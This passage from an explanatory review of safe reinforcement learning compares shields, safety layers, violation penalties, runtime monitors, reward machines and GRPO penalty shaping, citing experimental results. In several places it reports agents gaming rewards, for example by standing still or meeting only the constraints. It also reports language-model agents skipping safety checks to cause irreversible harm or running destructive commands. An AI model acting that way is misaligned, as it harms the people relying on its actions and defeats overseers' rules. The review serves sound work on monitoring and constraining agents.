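The test after training is cleaner, because it compares agents trained behind the same strict shield with and without the penalty. An aggressive agent, which tried to cut off its rival, played 1,000 games after each kind of training. With the shield removed, it won 698 games if it had trained with blocking only, 776 if it had trained with blocking and the penalty, and 870 if it had trained with no shield. The penalty thus closed a little under half of the gap between training with blocking only and training with no shield. With the shield back on, the agents won between 906 and 925 games each, and the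 one that had trained without a shield won 913.

So shielding made training safer and more rewarding here but didn't produce a better player. The unshielded agent was penalized too, though, since it lost 100 points whenever it lost a game. The paper suggests that direct experience of losing was easier to learn from than the shield's penalties. A crash immediately follows the move that causes it, whereas the shield penalizes moves that might lead to a crash several steps later.

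### The 2018 safety layer

In Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, blocking beat penalties outright. Their monitor, which they call a safety layer, corrects each action before the agent executes it. It first learns from 1,000 episodes of random actions how much an action changes a safety measurement, such as the agent's position relative to a wall. It uses a linear approximation:

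next measurement ≈ current measurement + g · action

A small neural network estimates the sensitivity g from the current state. If the predicted measurement exceeds the limit, the layer changes the action just enough to bring the prediction back to the limit. Suppose a ball at position 0.85 must not go past 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves it by 0.1 before the next decision. A proposed velocity of 1 would take it to 0.95, so the layer reduces the velocity to 0.5.

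In two of the four tasks, the agent keeps a ball close to a moving target without leaving a box. In the other two, it steers a spaceship to a fixed target without touching the walls. Leaving the box or touching a wall ends the episode. Dalal and colleagues compared DDPG, an ordinary learning algorithm, with DDPG plus penalties near the walls and DDPG plus the safety layer but no penalties. They trained each version with ten seeds.

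The safety layer prevented every violation in all four tasks, and agents that used it learned fastest. Adding penalties to the ordinary algorithm improved its results in the ball tasks but still left many violations. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target. The ordinary algorithm never learned a reasonable policy there, and penalties made its results worse.

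The spaceship penalty was as large as the only reward. The agent earned 1,000 points for reaching the target and lost 1,000 for being too close to a wall. Dalal and colleagues tried six widths for the penalised strip along each wall and kept the best one for each task, but they didn't try smaller penalties. The corridor is 1 unit wide, so the widest strips, at 0.23 on each side, covered almost half of it. An agent exploring at random could collect many penalties before it first reached the target. It might then learn to avoid the walls without ever learning that reaching the target earned points.

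The scoring also puts the penalised agents at a disadvantage. Dalal and colleagues report "highly negative episodic returns" for them in the spaceship tasks. The task reward is never negative, so these scores must include the penalties, which no other agent in the comparison received. The violation counts don't have this problem, and the safety layer still does clearly better on them.

The study didn't combine the safety layer with a penalty. It also reports no test of the trained agents with the layer removed, so it's unclear whether they depend on it. In recordings of one spaceship task, though, the layer corrected the agent less and less as training went on. That agent was learning to avoid the walls without any penalty.

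### Shields in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly find that shielded agents learn faster or earn more than agents that only face penalties. In the two grid worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, every agent lost 1 point for falling into lava or being caught by an opponent. Agents with a shield earned high rewards early in training. Without a shield, agents in the slippery cliff world eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling, and agents facing the opponent never learned an effective way to avoid it. These results are averages of five runs.

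*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) tests a softer shield on an agent that drives through a city grid. At each intersection, the agent picks a direction and drives to the next intersection. The shield multiplies the probability of each choice by the estimated chance that the whole drive there is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent would otherwise choose equally between two streets with safety estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, the shield makes it take the safer street 90% of the time.

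They compared shielding with a violation penalty and with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty's weight during training. Over ten seeds on each of two maps, the shielded agents had fewer violations than all the others and quickly learned an optimal policy. On the larger map, a shield that learned its safety estimates during training cut total violations by 87% compared with no shield and by 83% compared with the Lagrangian method. A violation ended the episode, and the only reward was 1 point at the goal, so this task resembles the spaceship tasks more than the docking ones.

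*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap in reward. In one of its tasks, the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. After 10 million steps, unshielded PPO agents averaged 142 points in training and met the oxygen rule in only 19% of episodes. Agents with one of four shields averaged 224 to 377 points and always met the rule. Two methods that restrict violations through the learning objective, one of them Lagrangian, produced agents that were safe but achieved very little, like the SAC agents in the docking task. These agents also met the rule in every episode, but they averaged about 20 points.

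Their other task, controlling a pump in a mine, gave a less one-sided result. Agents with the team's adaptive shield averaged −807 in training, compared with −883 without a shield. Agents trained with the Lagrangian method averaged −755 and obeyed the rules just as reliably. Their results varied widely between runs and they used a different underlying algorithm, so the higher average doesn't establish that the Lagrangian method was better, but shielding had no clear advantage over it in training.

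Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran each configuration 100 times in five environments. Their unshielded agents received a penalty for every violation. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a delayed risk. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes with only the penalty and in 0% with the team's standard shield, though the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12 with the shield. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the penalised agents had an accident in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% for the shielded ones. They also earned far more reward (30.35 against 8.27).

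Brorholt and colleagues attribute this result to frequent gains outweighing the occasional penalty. Discounting may also have contributed. With their discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 75 steps away counts for less than a two-thousandth of its full value. Blocking can have the same weakness. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer also let the agent take the risky road.

Blocking can also slow learning. At first, the shields in this study had little data about the environment and treated unfamiliar actions as dangerous. When such a shield restricted the agent's random exploration, the agent tended to settle on the first acceptable route and miss better ones. In two other environments, one with an aircraft and one with sinkholes, the standard shield made little difference to the safety of the final policy.

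### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. A spaceship that touches a wall has to start again, and it gets no reward until it reaches the target. Blocking removes those restarts, as it did in WiseML's grids. In the docking task, a speeding spacecraft carries on and gets a small reward for every metre it moves closer, so it can learn a lot without blocking.

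The penalties also differed in size and in what triggered them. In docking, the agent lost about 0.1 for each step on which it broke the rule, a tenth of what a docking earned. Slowing down was also part of docking anyway. The spaceship lost as much as the whole task was worth just for being near a wall. The safety-layer study is therefore good evidence that large penalties over a wide area can go badly wrong, but weak evidence against small penalties for actual violations only.

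The choice of algorithm explains less. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that algorithms like PPO, which learn from their own current behaviour, benefit more from a monitor than algorithms like SAC, which reuse older experience. But DDPG also benefited greatly from the safety layer, even though it reuses older experience.

Another difference is that Dalal and colleagues tested their agents with the safety layer in place, whereas Hamilton and colleagues ranked theirs with the monitor off. In 2D docking with PPO, this choice affects which agents do better. With the monitor on, agents trained with only blocking docked in 85–96% of episodes, compared with 67–91% for agents trained with only the penalty. With it off, the blocking-only agents did worse than the penalty-only agents for three of the four monitor types. In 3D docking, the penalty-only agents did better for three of the four types,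 whether the monitor was on or off. With the fourth, the implicit filter, almost no agent could dock while the monitor was on.

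## What can a monitor report besides pass or fail?

A monitor can report how far the agent has got with a rule, how comfortably the agent is meeting it, or how likely a violation is. Reporting progress seems to matter most, because some rules are close to unlearnable without that information. Numeric scores have helped a lot in some control tasks and hardly at all in small grids. Judging by the best-controlled comparison, they mainly widen the agent's safety margin rather than make it obey more often.

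### From a rule to a state machine

The rule "turn on the light before entering the second room", for example, fits WiseML's precedence pattern. A monitor can check it without storing the robot's full history. It only has to track which of three states the rule is in, and the only events that matter are turning on the light and entering the second room.

| Monitor state | If the light comes on | If the robot enters | Verdict |
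|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | go to Lit | go to Broken | undecided |
| Lit | stay | stay | satisfied |
| Broken | stay | stay | violated |

The monitor starts in Dark. At each step it reads the latest events, follows the matching entry in the table and outputs the verdict. Lit is permanent because nothing the robot does later can change whether the light came on first. Software can build machines like this from a temporal formula. If the machine also outputs rewards, such as −1 for moving from Dark to Broken, researchers call it a reward machine.

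Some monitors split "undecided" into two verdicts, depending on whether the rule would be satisfied if the run ended now. In Dark, the robot hasn't entered, so the verdict is "currently true". If the rule were instead "turn on the light and then enter", the verdict in Dark would be "currently false", because the robot hasn't done either yet.

### Why the agent needs the monitor's state

Suppose the robot observes only its position, not the light. When it moves forward from the doorway, the reward is −1 if the monitor is in Dark and 0 if the monitor is in Lit. Standard learning algorithms assume that the expected reward depends only on the current state and action, so they average the two. If the light had come on in half of the robot's earlier attempts, the robot would estimate the reward for this step at −0.5, which is wrong in both cases. It also couldn't learn to go back to the switch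 only when the light is off, because it can't tell the two situations apart.

The remedy is to give the agent the monitor's state along with its own. "Doorway, Dark" and "doorway, Lit" then count as different states, with rewards of −1 and 0. If the robot has 40 possible positions, the enlarged problem has at most 120 states. The agent needs no other memory of the past, since some optimal policy for the enlarged problem depends only on the current pair of states. However, because the policy now takes the monitor's state as an input, the monitor has to keep running after training, even if it no longer issues rewards or blocks anything.

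*RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023), an early tool, connects a popular library of training environments to monitors written in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which describes permitted sequences of events. Its sample settings give a reward of 1 for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for the two provisional verdicts. The agent receives the reward but not the monitor's state.

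Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, tested the effect of this omission. Their agent had to visit the letters A, B, C and D in order on a grid. Moving to C was correct after visiting A and B, but moving there earlier failed the task. Within 1,000 episodes, agents that could see the monitor's state learned to succeed consistently, while agents trained with RMLGym never became reliable.

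They also trained agents that could see the monitor's state but received rewards only for its verdicts, not for completing stages. These agents did about as well in the end and reached consistent success slightly earlier. So the improvement over RMLGym came from seeing the state, and the stage rewards made little difference on a task this short.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses a similar task, in which an agent must pick up a key and then open a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, agents with a reward machine averaged 0.98 out of a possible 1, and agents without one averaged 0.20. Both averaged 0.97 on a 7 × 7 grid, but on a 6 × 6 grid the averages were 0.95 with a reward machine and 0.18 without. There were only five training runs per setting, so a few failed runs can change these averages a lot. The reward machine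 also attached a reward to each stage, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its memory from the effect of the extra rewards.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also used a yes-or-no report to end training episodes early. In their version of cart-pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart had to visit region A and then stay in region B. Each step earned 1 point at first, 2 after the cart had reached A, and 10 in B. Some agents kept earning 2 points a step and never went on to B. The team added a rule that ended the episode if the cart stayed on A's side of the track for 300 steps in a row. With the rule, all ten training runs reached a total of about 3,000 points, whereas some runs without it had stayed at around 800.

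### A number instead of a verdict

Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about measurements that change over time, such as distances and speeds. Besides a pass or fail verdict, it defines a score called robustness, which is positive if the rule holds and negative if it doesn't. The size of the score is the margin by which the rule holds or fails. For "stay at least 2 metres from the wall", a robot 5 metres away scores 3 and a robot 1 metre away scores −1.

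Simple operations combine these scores. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

The robot's distance from the doorway measures how safely it is outside, and counts as negative once it has entered. The light rule requires the robot to stay outside at every step before the light comes on, so the score is the smallest distance during that time. Here is how both monitors evaluate one run.

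| Step | Distance from doorway | Light | Yes-or-no verdict | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m | off | undecided | 3 |
| 2 | 1 m | off | undecided | 1 |
| 3 | 2 m | off | undecided | 1 |
| 4 | 2 m | on | satisfied | 1 |
| 5 | −1 m (inside) | on | satisfied | 1 |

At step 2 the verdict hasn't changed, but the score has dropped from 3 to 1, so the robot gets a warning before any violation. If the robot had gone half a metre inside at step 3, the verdict would have become "violated" and the score −0.5. But a designer who used this score as the reward at every step would reward the robot for staying away from the doorway. That would discourage the robot from going to the switch if the switch were next to the door, as it is in WiseML's grids.

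The score of an unfinished run can still change, so Gómez Ruiz and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the final score. After step 2, the final score can't exceed 1 but could still fall to any negative value. From step 4 on, the final score is certain to be 1. If the upper bound drops below zero, a violation is certain.

A numerical score still depends on history. At step 3 the robot is 2 metres from the doorway, but the score is 1 because of where the robot was at step 2. The agent therefore needs to know the smallest distance so far as well as whether the monitor is in Dark or Lit. Adalat and Belardinelli build monitors that keep running values like this in registers. Their formal definition of the enlarged state includes the monitor's states but omits the registers, so their proof that the agent needs no further memory holds only if the register values count as part of the state.

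One way to avoid long histories is to score short stretches of behaviour instead of whole episodes. In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (2019), Balakrishnan and Deshmukh used stretches of 15 steps for cart-pole and 100 for a simulated quadrotor. On both tasks, their agents learned faster than agents with conventional hand-written rewards. The cart-pole rule was also stricter than the conventional reward (a pole within 2 degrees of upright, not 12), so the numeric scoring wasn't the only difference.

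Combining measurements on different scales can distort the score. In one example, a quadrotor has to come within 5 centimetres of a target while turning at no more than 5 degrees per second. Suppose it is half a metre too far away and turning 20 degrees per second too fast. The monitor scores "and" by taking the smaller of the two margins, −0.5 and −20, so the score is −20, and flying closer to the target doesn't improve it.

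Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace the history with a clock. Before training, the designer constructs a "tube", a safe region that moves and changes size over time, such that any path inside it satisfies the rule. With a round tube, the reward is proportional to

radius at time t − distance from the centre at time t

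An agent 0.5 metres from the centre of a tube with a radius of 2 metres gets a reward of 1.5 before scaling. The agent needs only its current state and the time. But the tube commits the agent to one way of satisfying the rule. Another path might obey the rule just as well with less effort but earn a negative reward for leaving the tube.

### Numeric monitors against yes-or-no monitors

Adalat and Belardinelli compared the two kinds of monitor and the hand-written reward in each of 12 standard environments. Their numeric monitors score every rule from 0 to 1, which avoids mismatched scales. If the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode, whatever the agent scores on the other rules.

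Agents trained on different rewards were compared on a separate measure of task completion, which the agents never saw. This measure rates the end of each episode from 0 to 100%. The figures below are averages over all of training, so they reflect both how fast the agents learned and how well they ended up doing.

| Environment | Hand-written reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Numeric monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
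| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Cartpole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
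| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The numeric monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in 11 of the 12 environments, though often by very little. The hand-written reward beat both monitors in nine. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that hand-written rewards sometimes use information that the agent can't observe, and they did not let their monitors use such information.

The small differences are weak evidence about the value of numeric reports. In Frozen Lake, both monitors used the same yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent had reached the goal, yet the results differed by 3.2 percentage points. Other details of how the monitors give rewards must have caused that gap, and they could equally explain gaps of one to three points elsewhere. Adalat and Belardinelli avoided distances in several of the grids because a straight-line distance ignores obstacles and can draw the agent towards a dead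 end.

The two largest gaps also call for caution. In Acrobot, the agent must swing a two-part arm up to a target height. The numeric monitor gave reaching the target five times as much weight as the yes-or-no monitor did, and it had an extra rule rewarding upward speed. It could also give credit for partial height, which probably helped a lot, but the experiment changed all three at once.

In Pendulum, both monitors had the same rules and weights, but the yes-or-no version as defined counts the pendulum as upright only if it is exactly vertical, which will almost never happen. Unniyankal and colleagues had trained agents on the same task with a yes-or-no monitor that accepted any angle within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of vertical. Their agents learned about as fast as agents that received a numeric score at every step, and both groups did better than agents that received a numeric score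 only at the end of the episode. A sensible tolerance and frequent feedback may therefore provide much of the benefit of a numeric report in this task.

In the six grid environments, agents with the numeric monitor converged in fewer episodes in three (Cliff Walking, Frozen Lake and Taxi) and in more episodes in the other three (Island Navigation, Conveyor Belt and Sokoban). The convergence test compares averages over five intervals of 32 episodes, or 160 in total, but some reported times are far shorter, such as 2.3 episodes for Cliff Walking. These times may mark the start of the stable period. In Acrobot, agents with the yes-or-no monitor converged on a poor policy, completing less than 5% of the task.

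Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, made a cleaner comparison by running yes-or-no and numeric versions of the same reward machine. They used cart-pole and four robot-arm or robot-hand environments. The agent had to move to one side, then to the other, without going too far in either direction. In a harder variant, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to a side.

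In the numeric version, the machine can be partly in one state and partly in another. If the agent is 0.5 units past the edge of a target region, half the weight moves to the next state, and if it is 1 unit past, all the weight moves. The agent therefore earns more reward for going well inside the region.

Agents trained with either version satisfied the rules about equally often, but those with the numeric version usually did so by wider margins. Both groups mostly did better than agents that received the raw robustness score as their reward and had to work out the history themselves, from stored observations or with a neural network that has memory. The agents with the raw score did much worse when the time limit was added, even though their reward was numeric too. The right memory mattered more than a numeric reward for learning to obey these rules at all.

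### Rules that count and take parameters

RML rules can store values, so an RML monitor can check a rule such as "visit B as many times as you visited A" for any number of visits. An ordinary state machine can't do this because it has a fixed number of states. The RML monitor's state is the part of the rule that the agent still has to complete. For example, "visit D three times" becomes "visit D twice" after the next visit to D.

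Donnelly and colleagues tested this on the letter grid. Visiting A now showed the agent a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent then had to visit B, C and finally D, N times. They compared their RML reward machines with counting reward automata, reward machines with built-in counters. The automata failed whenever N was above 3, while agents with the RML monitor learned the task for every N.

This result is about how easily a designer can write the rule. The automata failed because the researchers had defined input events only for numbers up to 3, a limit they describe as arbitrary. The automata could have handled larger numbers if more events had been defined, but RML needs only a single variable to cover them all.

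For N up to 3, the RML agents learned faster than agents that used an automaton with ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each state and action. They learned more slowly than agents that used counterfactual Q-learning, which also works out what each step would have earned in other states of the automaton. Donnelly and colleagues suggest adding this technique to RML monitors.

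Stored values can also make learning harder. If a count has no upper limit, the monitor has infinitely many possible states, and Q-learning loses its usual guarantee of convergence. The experiments avoided this by limiting N to 10. They included no safety tasks, so they leave open whether counting rules help agents learn to behave safely.

### Forecasting a violation

A robustness score measures a margin, not a probability. A robot 1 metre from a dark doorway might be about to enter or turning back. A forecasting monitor estimates the probability of a violation later in the run. The probabilistic shields in the previous section also estimate risk, but they use the estimate to restrict actions.

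In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) forecast violations from an agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the return from each available action. Their system groups states with similar Q-values and records which groups the agent has visited so far in the episode. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, then estimates the probability that the episode will be unsafe. For a driving task, they trained the forest on 4,000 episodes, 222 of which ended in a collision.

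The system also calculates a confidence interval from how much the trees disagree. Suppose the estimate is 46%, the interval runs from 40% to 52%, and the alarm threshold is 50%. An alarm based on the top of the interval sounds now, one based on the estimate sounds only once the estimate reaches 50%, and one based on the bottom of the interval sounds last. Earlier alarms leave more time to act but produce more false alarms. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the top of the interval. In driving, cart-pole and car-climbing tasks, their system predicted violations about halfway through an episode, with few false alarms.

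The forecasts were used to monitor trained agents, not as rewards. A penalty for a high forecast would reach the agent earlier than a penalty for the violation itself, which could make it easier to learn from. But it would also change the agent's returns, and therefore the Q-values that the forecast depends on. A forecaster trained on the old Q-values could become inaccurate as the agent learned, so the designer would probably have to keep retraining it.

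## Why can a penalty speed learning, and when does it stall it?

A penalty can speed learning because it arrives early, while the task reward may come only after a long run of correct actions. It stalls learning when the agent can avoid the penalty more easily than it can do the task. The same penalty rule can speed or stall learning on the same task, depending on the size of the penalty.

### Early and specific feedback

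The robot in the room earns no task reward until it first reaches the goal, so all its earlier attempts have the same return and give it no reason to prefer one move to another. With a violation penalty, it can learn that stepping onto the wet floor is bad the first time it does so. Bahrpeyma lists sparse and delayed rewards among the main obstacles to efficient reinforcement learning, and this kind of penalty is neither sparse nor delayed.

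A penalty can also identify the action responsible for a failure. If an agent fails after 50 steps and receives 0, the learning algorithm has to compare many attempts to find out which step was at fault. If the monitor reports a violation on step 12, the algorithm can immediately make that action less likely. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tested this on a language model that had to complete chains of file operations. A rule-checking program gave credits and penalties to the individual tool calls that earned them. When Li and Shi instead added the same amounts to the score of the whole attempt, the model needed twice as many episodes to reach the same success rate. The test combined credits and penalties, so it is unknown how much of the difference was due to penalties.

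Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, varied only the size of the penalty. Their agents played a simple strategy game, earning 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. Many commands are invalid, for example because they address an empty square. These commands aren't dangerous, but the training program penalised them just as it would a violation. These are the averages of four runs on the smallest map (4 × 4 squares).

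| Penalty per invalid command | Final return | Share of training needed to solve the task | Invalid choices of unit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.25 | 36% | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 14% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 51% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | never solved | 0 |

The smallest penalty cut the training time by more than half, and the largest prevented learning. The middle rows are less certain, because one failed run out of four would lower the average return from 40 to 30.

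The agents with the largest penalty found their first reward as early as the others, about 0.5% of the way into training, but ended up harvesting nothing. The total penalty per episode may explain why. Only about 2 of the 16 squares hold a unit the agent can command, so an agent choosing at random picks a wrong square seven times in eight and collects about 175 penalties over a 200-step episode. At 0.01 each, they add up to 1.75 points, a little less than one delivered resource earns. At 1 each, they add up to 175 points, far more than the few points from harvesting.

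On three larger maps, where a random command is even less likely to be valid, no penalty size worked. Most of the penalised agents learned to avoid invalid commands but earned a point or less per episode. Agents with invalid commands masked out solved every map, which fits the earlier results on blocking.

### Standing still

Engineers who train legged robots know this problem well. They penalise forceful or jerky movement to protect the hardware, and the robot may respond by not moving. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, found that low penalties on joint torque and speed produced unnatural movement, while high ones made the robot stand still. They describe standing as a local minimum of the cost. Walking well would be better than standing, but the first clumsy attempts are worse, so small improvements never lead the robot from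 standing to walking well.

They solved this by phasing in the penalties. They multiplied every cost unrelated to the main objective by a factor that started at 0.3 and rose with each round of training, to about 0.41 after 100 rounds and 0.94 after 1,000. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem of a robot that stands still, and a similar solution with a factor that starts at zero.

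*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) measured how much this order matters. Some agents trained on the task reward alone until they stopped improving, then on a reward that also included terms for smoothness and effort. Others trained on the full reward from the start. Learning the task first raised the average success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% on four robot-arm tasks, and from 52.4% to 65.8% with a mobile robot. Each configuration was run with three seeds.

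Both groups were working toward the same final reward, so the same policy was optimal for both. On the robot-arm tasks, the agents that learned the task first also scored higher on the full reward, at 0.349 against 0.282, so the other agents were stuck with a worse policy rather than making a sensible compromise between the task and the extra terms. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that some of them learned to satisfy only the constraints. In some environments, the method lowered the full reward, mostly where agents never learned the task well and those in the comparison group collected the extra terms instead.

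Phasing in a safety penalty has a drawback that phasing in a smoothness penalty doesn't, because it leaves the agent with little reason to avoid violations early in training. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would need some other protection, such as a shield.

### Avoiding the wrong things

An agent can also learn to stay away from a useful place because it lies next to a hazard. Suppose the robot needs to press a switch beside the wet floor, and early in training it moves in one of four directions at random. Each move from the switch has a one-in-four chance of landing on the wet floor, so with a penalty of 1 the robot loses 0.25 points per move on average. It may learn to avoid the switch before it learns to stand there safely. The loss comes entirely from its random early moves, since a trained robot would lose nothing at the switch. The penalised spaceships in the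 safety-layer study may have had the same problem with their corridor.

A different problem arises when an action is wrong nearly everywhere but essential in one place. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corridor that leads to a staircase. The action "descend" achieves nothing in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. Because a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, the action also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent has ever reached it. When the agent does get there, it almost never tries to descend.

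Zabounidis and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of that action at the staircase:

probability ≤ e^(−K) / n

Here n is the number of actions and K is the suppression accumulated so far. With 10 actions and K = 5, the probability has fallen from 1 in 10 to less than 1 in 1,400. K grows faster when the action is worse in the places the agent visits, so a large penalty should worsen the problem, although the problem can arise without one. The proof assumes a simplified network in which the staircase and the corridor have similar internal representations. In deep networks, the researchers measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 between the representations of such states. They also count unsafe actions as invalid, so the result could apply to an action like opening a valve, which is dangerous at most times but necessary at one.

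Rewarding the agent for varying its choices keeps the probability of each action above a minimum. It also slows learning, because the agent keeps trying actions that really are useless.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Many language-model agents now learn by group-relative training, usually with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm scores each one against the others:

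advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the chance of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the number of attempts in the group. With a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, the chance is 66%.

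Suppose a model fails all four of its attempts at a task and breaks a safety rule in two of them. The penalty for breaking the rule is 1.

| Attempt | Broke the rule | Task reward | Advantage | Shaped reward | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| C | yes | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D | yes | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The shaped rewards have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. The penalty lets the model learn from a group that would otherwise have been wasted. But A and B failed too, and training now makes them more likely. If A consisted of giving up at once, the model becomes more likely to give up. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so making some attempts less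 likely makes others more likely, however poor they are.

The task reward may not discourage violations even when some attempts succeed. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) analyses a mistake that occurs in a share q of attempts and raises the chance of failure by r. Attempts with the mistake score, on average, (1 − q)r less than the group average. If breaking a rule has no effect on success, r is zero and training does not discourage it. If breaking the rule makes success more likely, r is negative and training encourages it. A penalty of λ changes the difference to (1 − q)(r + λ), so it discourages violations only if it is larger than the average task reward they gain.

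### Spread within a group

Li and Shi describe the effect of an added signal through the variance of rewards within the group. If O is the outcome reward, Φ the added signal and β its weight, the shaped reward is R = O + βΦ, and its variance is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

The last term measures whether the outcome and the added signal rise and fall together. In the table, the outcomes are all equal, so only the second term remains. It equals 0.25, so the group produces an update. Outcome rewards are also equal when every attempt succeeds, and a penalty can still separate clean successes from the others.

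A penalty can also remove variance. Suppose C and D succeed because they break the rule. The outcome rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and subtracting a penalty of 1 from the last two leaves four zeros. In the formula, 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0. The penalty has removed the group's learning signal about the task without adding one about the rule. Li and Shi reduce this risk by applying the penalty only to the offending action and normalising it separately from the outcome reward, so that the other actions in a successful attempt keep their credit.

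*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for normalising rewards separately. In a group of two attempts, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, even if the second attempt met one goal in the first case and two in the other. Normalising each reward before adding them preserves this difference.

Variance guarantees an update but not a useful one, as the attempt that gave up at once illustrates. Li and Shi therefore go too far in writing that a dense signal helps exactly when it supplies variance that the outcome lacks. A penalty also supplies no variance in groups without a violation, and if the model breaks a rule in 1% of its attempts, that is 92% of groups of eight.

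Making the penalty larger does little here. A penalty of 10 in the table would give rewards of 0, 0, −10 and −10, and the same advantages as before. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested larger penalties on harmless requests with a hidden hazard, such as a task where acting directly would occasionally cause irreversible damage. The model could check first, but this slightly lowered its reward. With ordinary GRPO, a model with 8 billion parameters caused harm in 99.7% of the episodes where the hazard was present, up from 91.6% before training. Multiplying the penalties by eight lowered this only to 94.3%. Two other models also remained more harmful than before training.

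Normalising also makes this worse because it can penalise a small loss of reward as heavily as a catastrophe. Suppose a check lowers the reward by 0.1 and the hazard is absent, so that in a group of four, three direct attempts earn 1 and the careful one earns 0.9. The careful attempt gets an advantage of −1.73. A catastrophic attempt also gets −1.73 when the other three attempts in its group earn equal rewards. Groups without a catastrophe are far more common, so the model learns to skip the check. Dong and colleagues instead gave extra weight to the worst attempts in each group, which cut the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of harm to 66.5%.

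### Penalties alongside an outcome reward

Li and Shi study agents that make phone calls for customers, but they tested their method on tasks that are easier to repeat. A program checks each action against fixed rules, penalising violations and crediting compliant steps, such as meeting a precondition. Training also includes a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and the credits and penalties fade out once the agent reliably complies.

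The first tests used small system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that has just been refused. Models trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. For models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the full method kept nearly 100% of episodes free of violations, and success stayed high. The chart of these results lists three seeds in its heading but five in its caption. By design, breaking these rules didn't affect whether the agent solved the task, so the results don't cover rules that make the task harder, like the one about the wet floor.

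They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a benchmark of real command-line tasks, with penalties for destructive commands such as deleting whole directories. Over five seeds, the penalised agents averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents trained only on the outcome. The penalised agents also took more productive actions, about 13 per episode compared with about 4, so they didn't reduce violations simply by doing less.

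Success rates were 0.097 with the penalty and 0.122 without it. Li and Shi call these equal, but both are so low, and vary so much between seeds, that even a loss of half the successes would be hard to distinguish from chance. The benchmark therefore shows that penalties can greatly reduce violations, but not whether they reduce performance.

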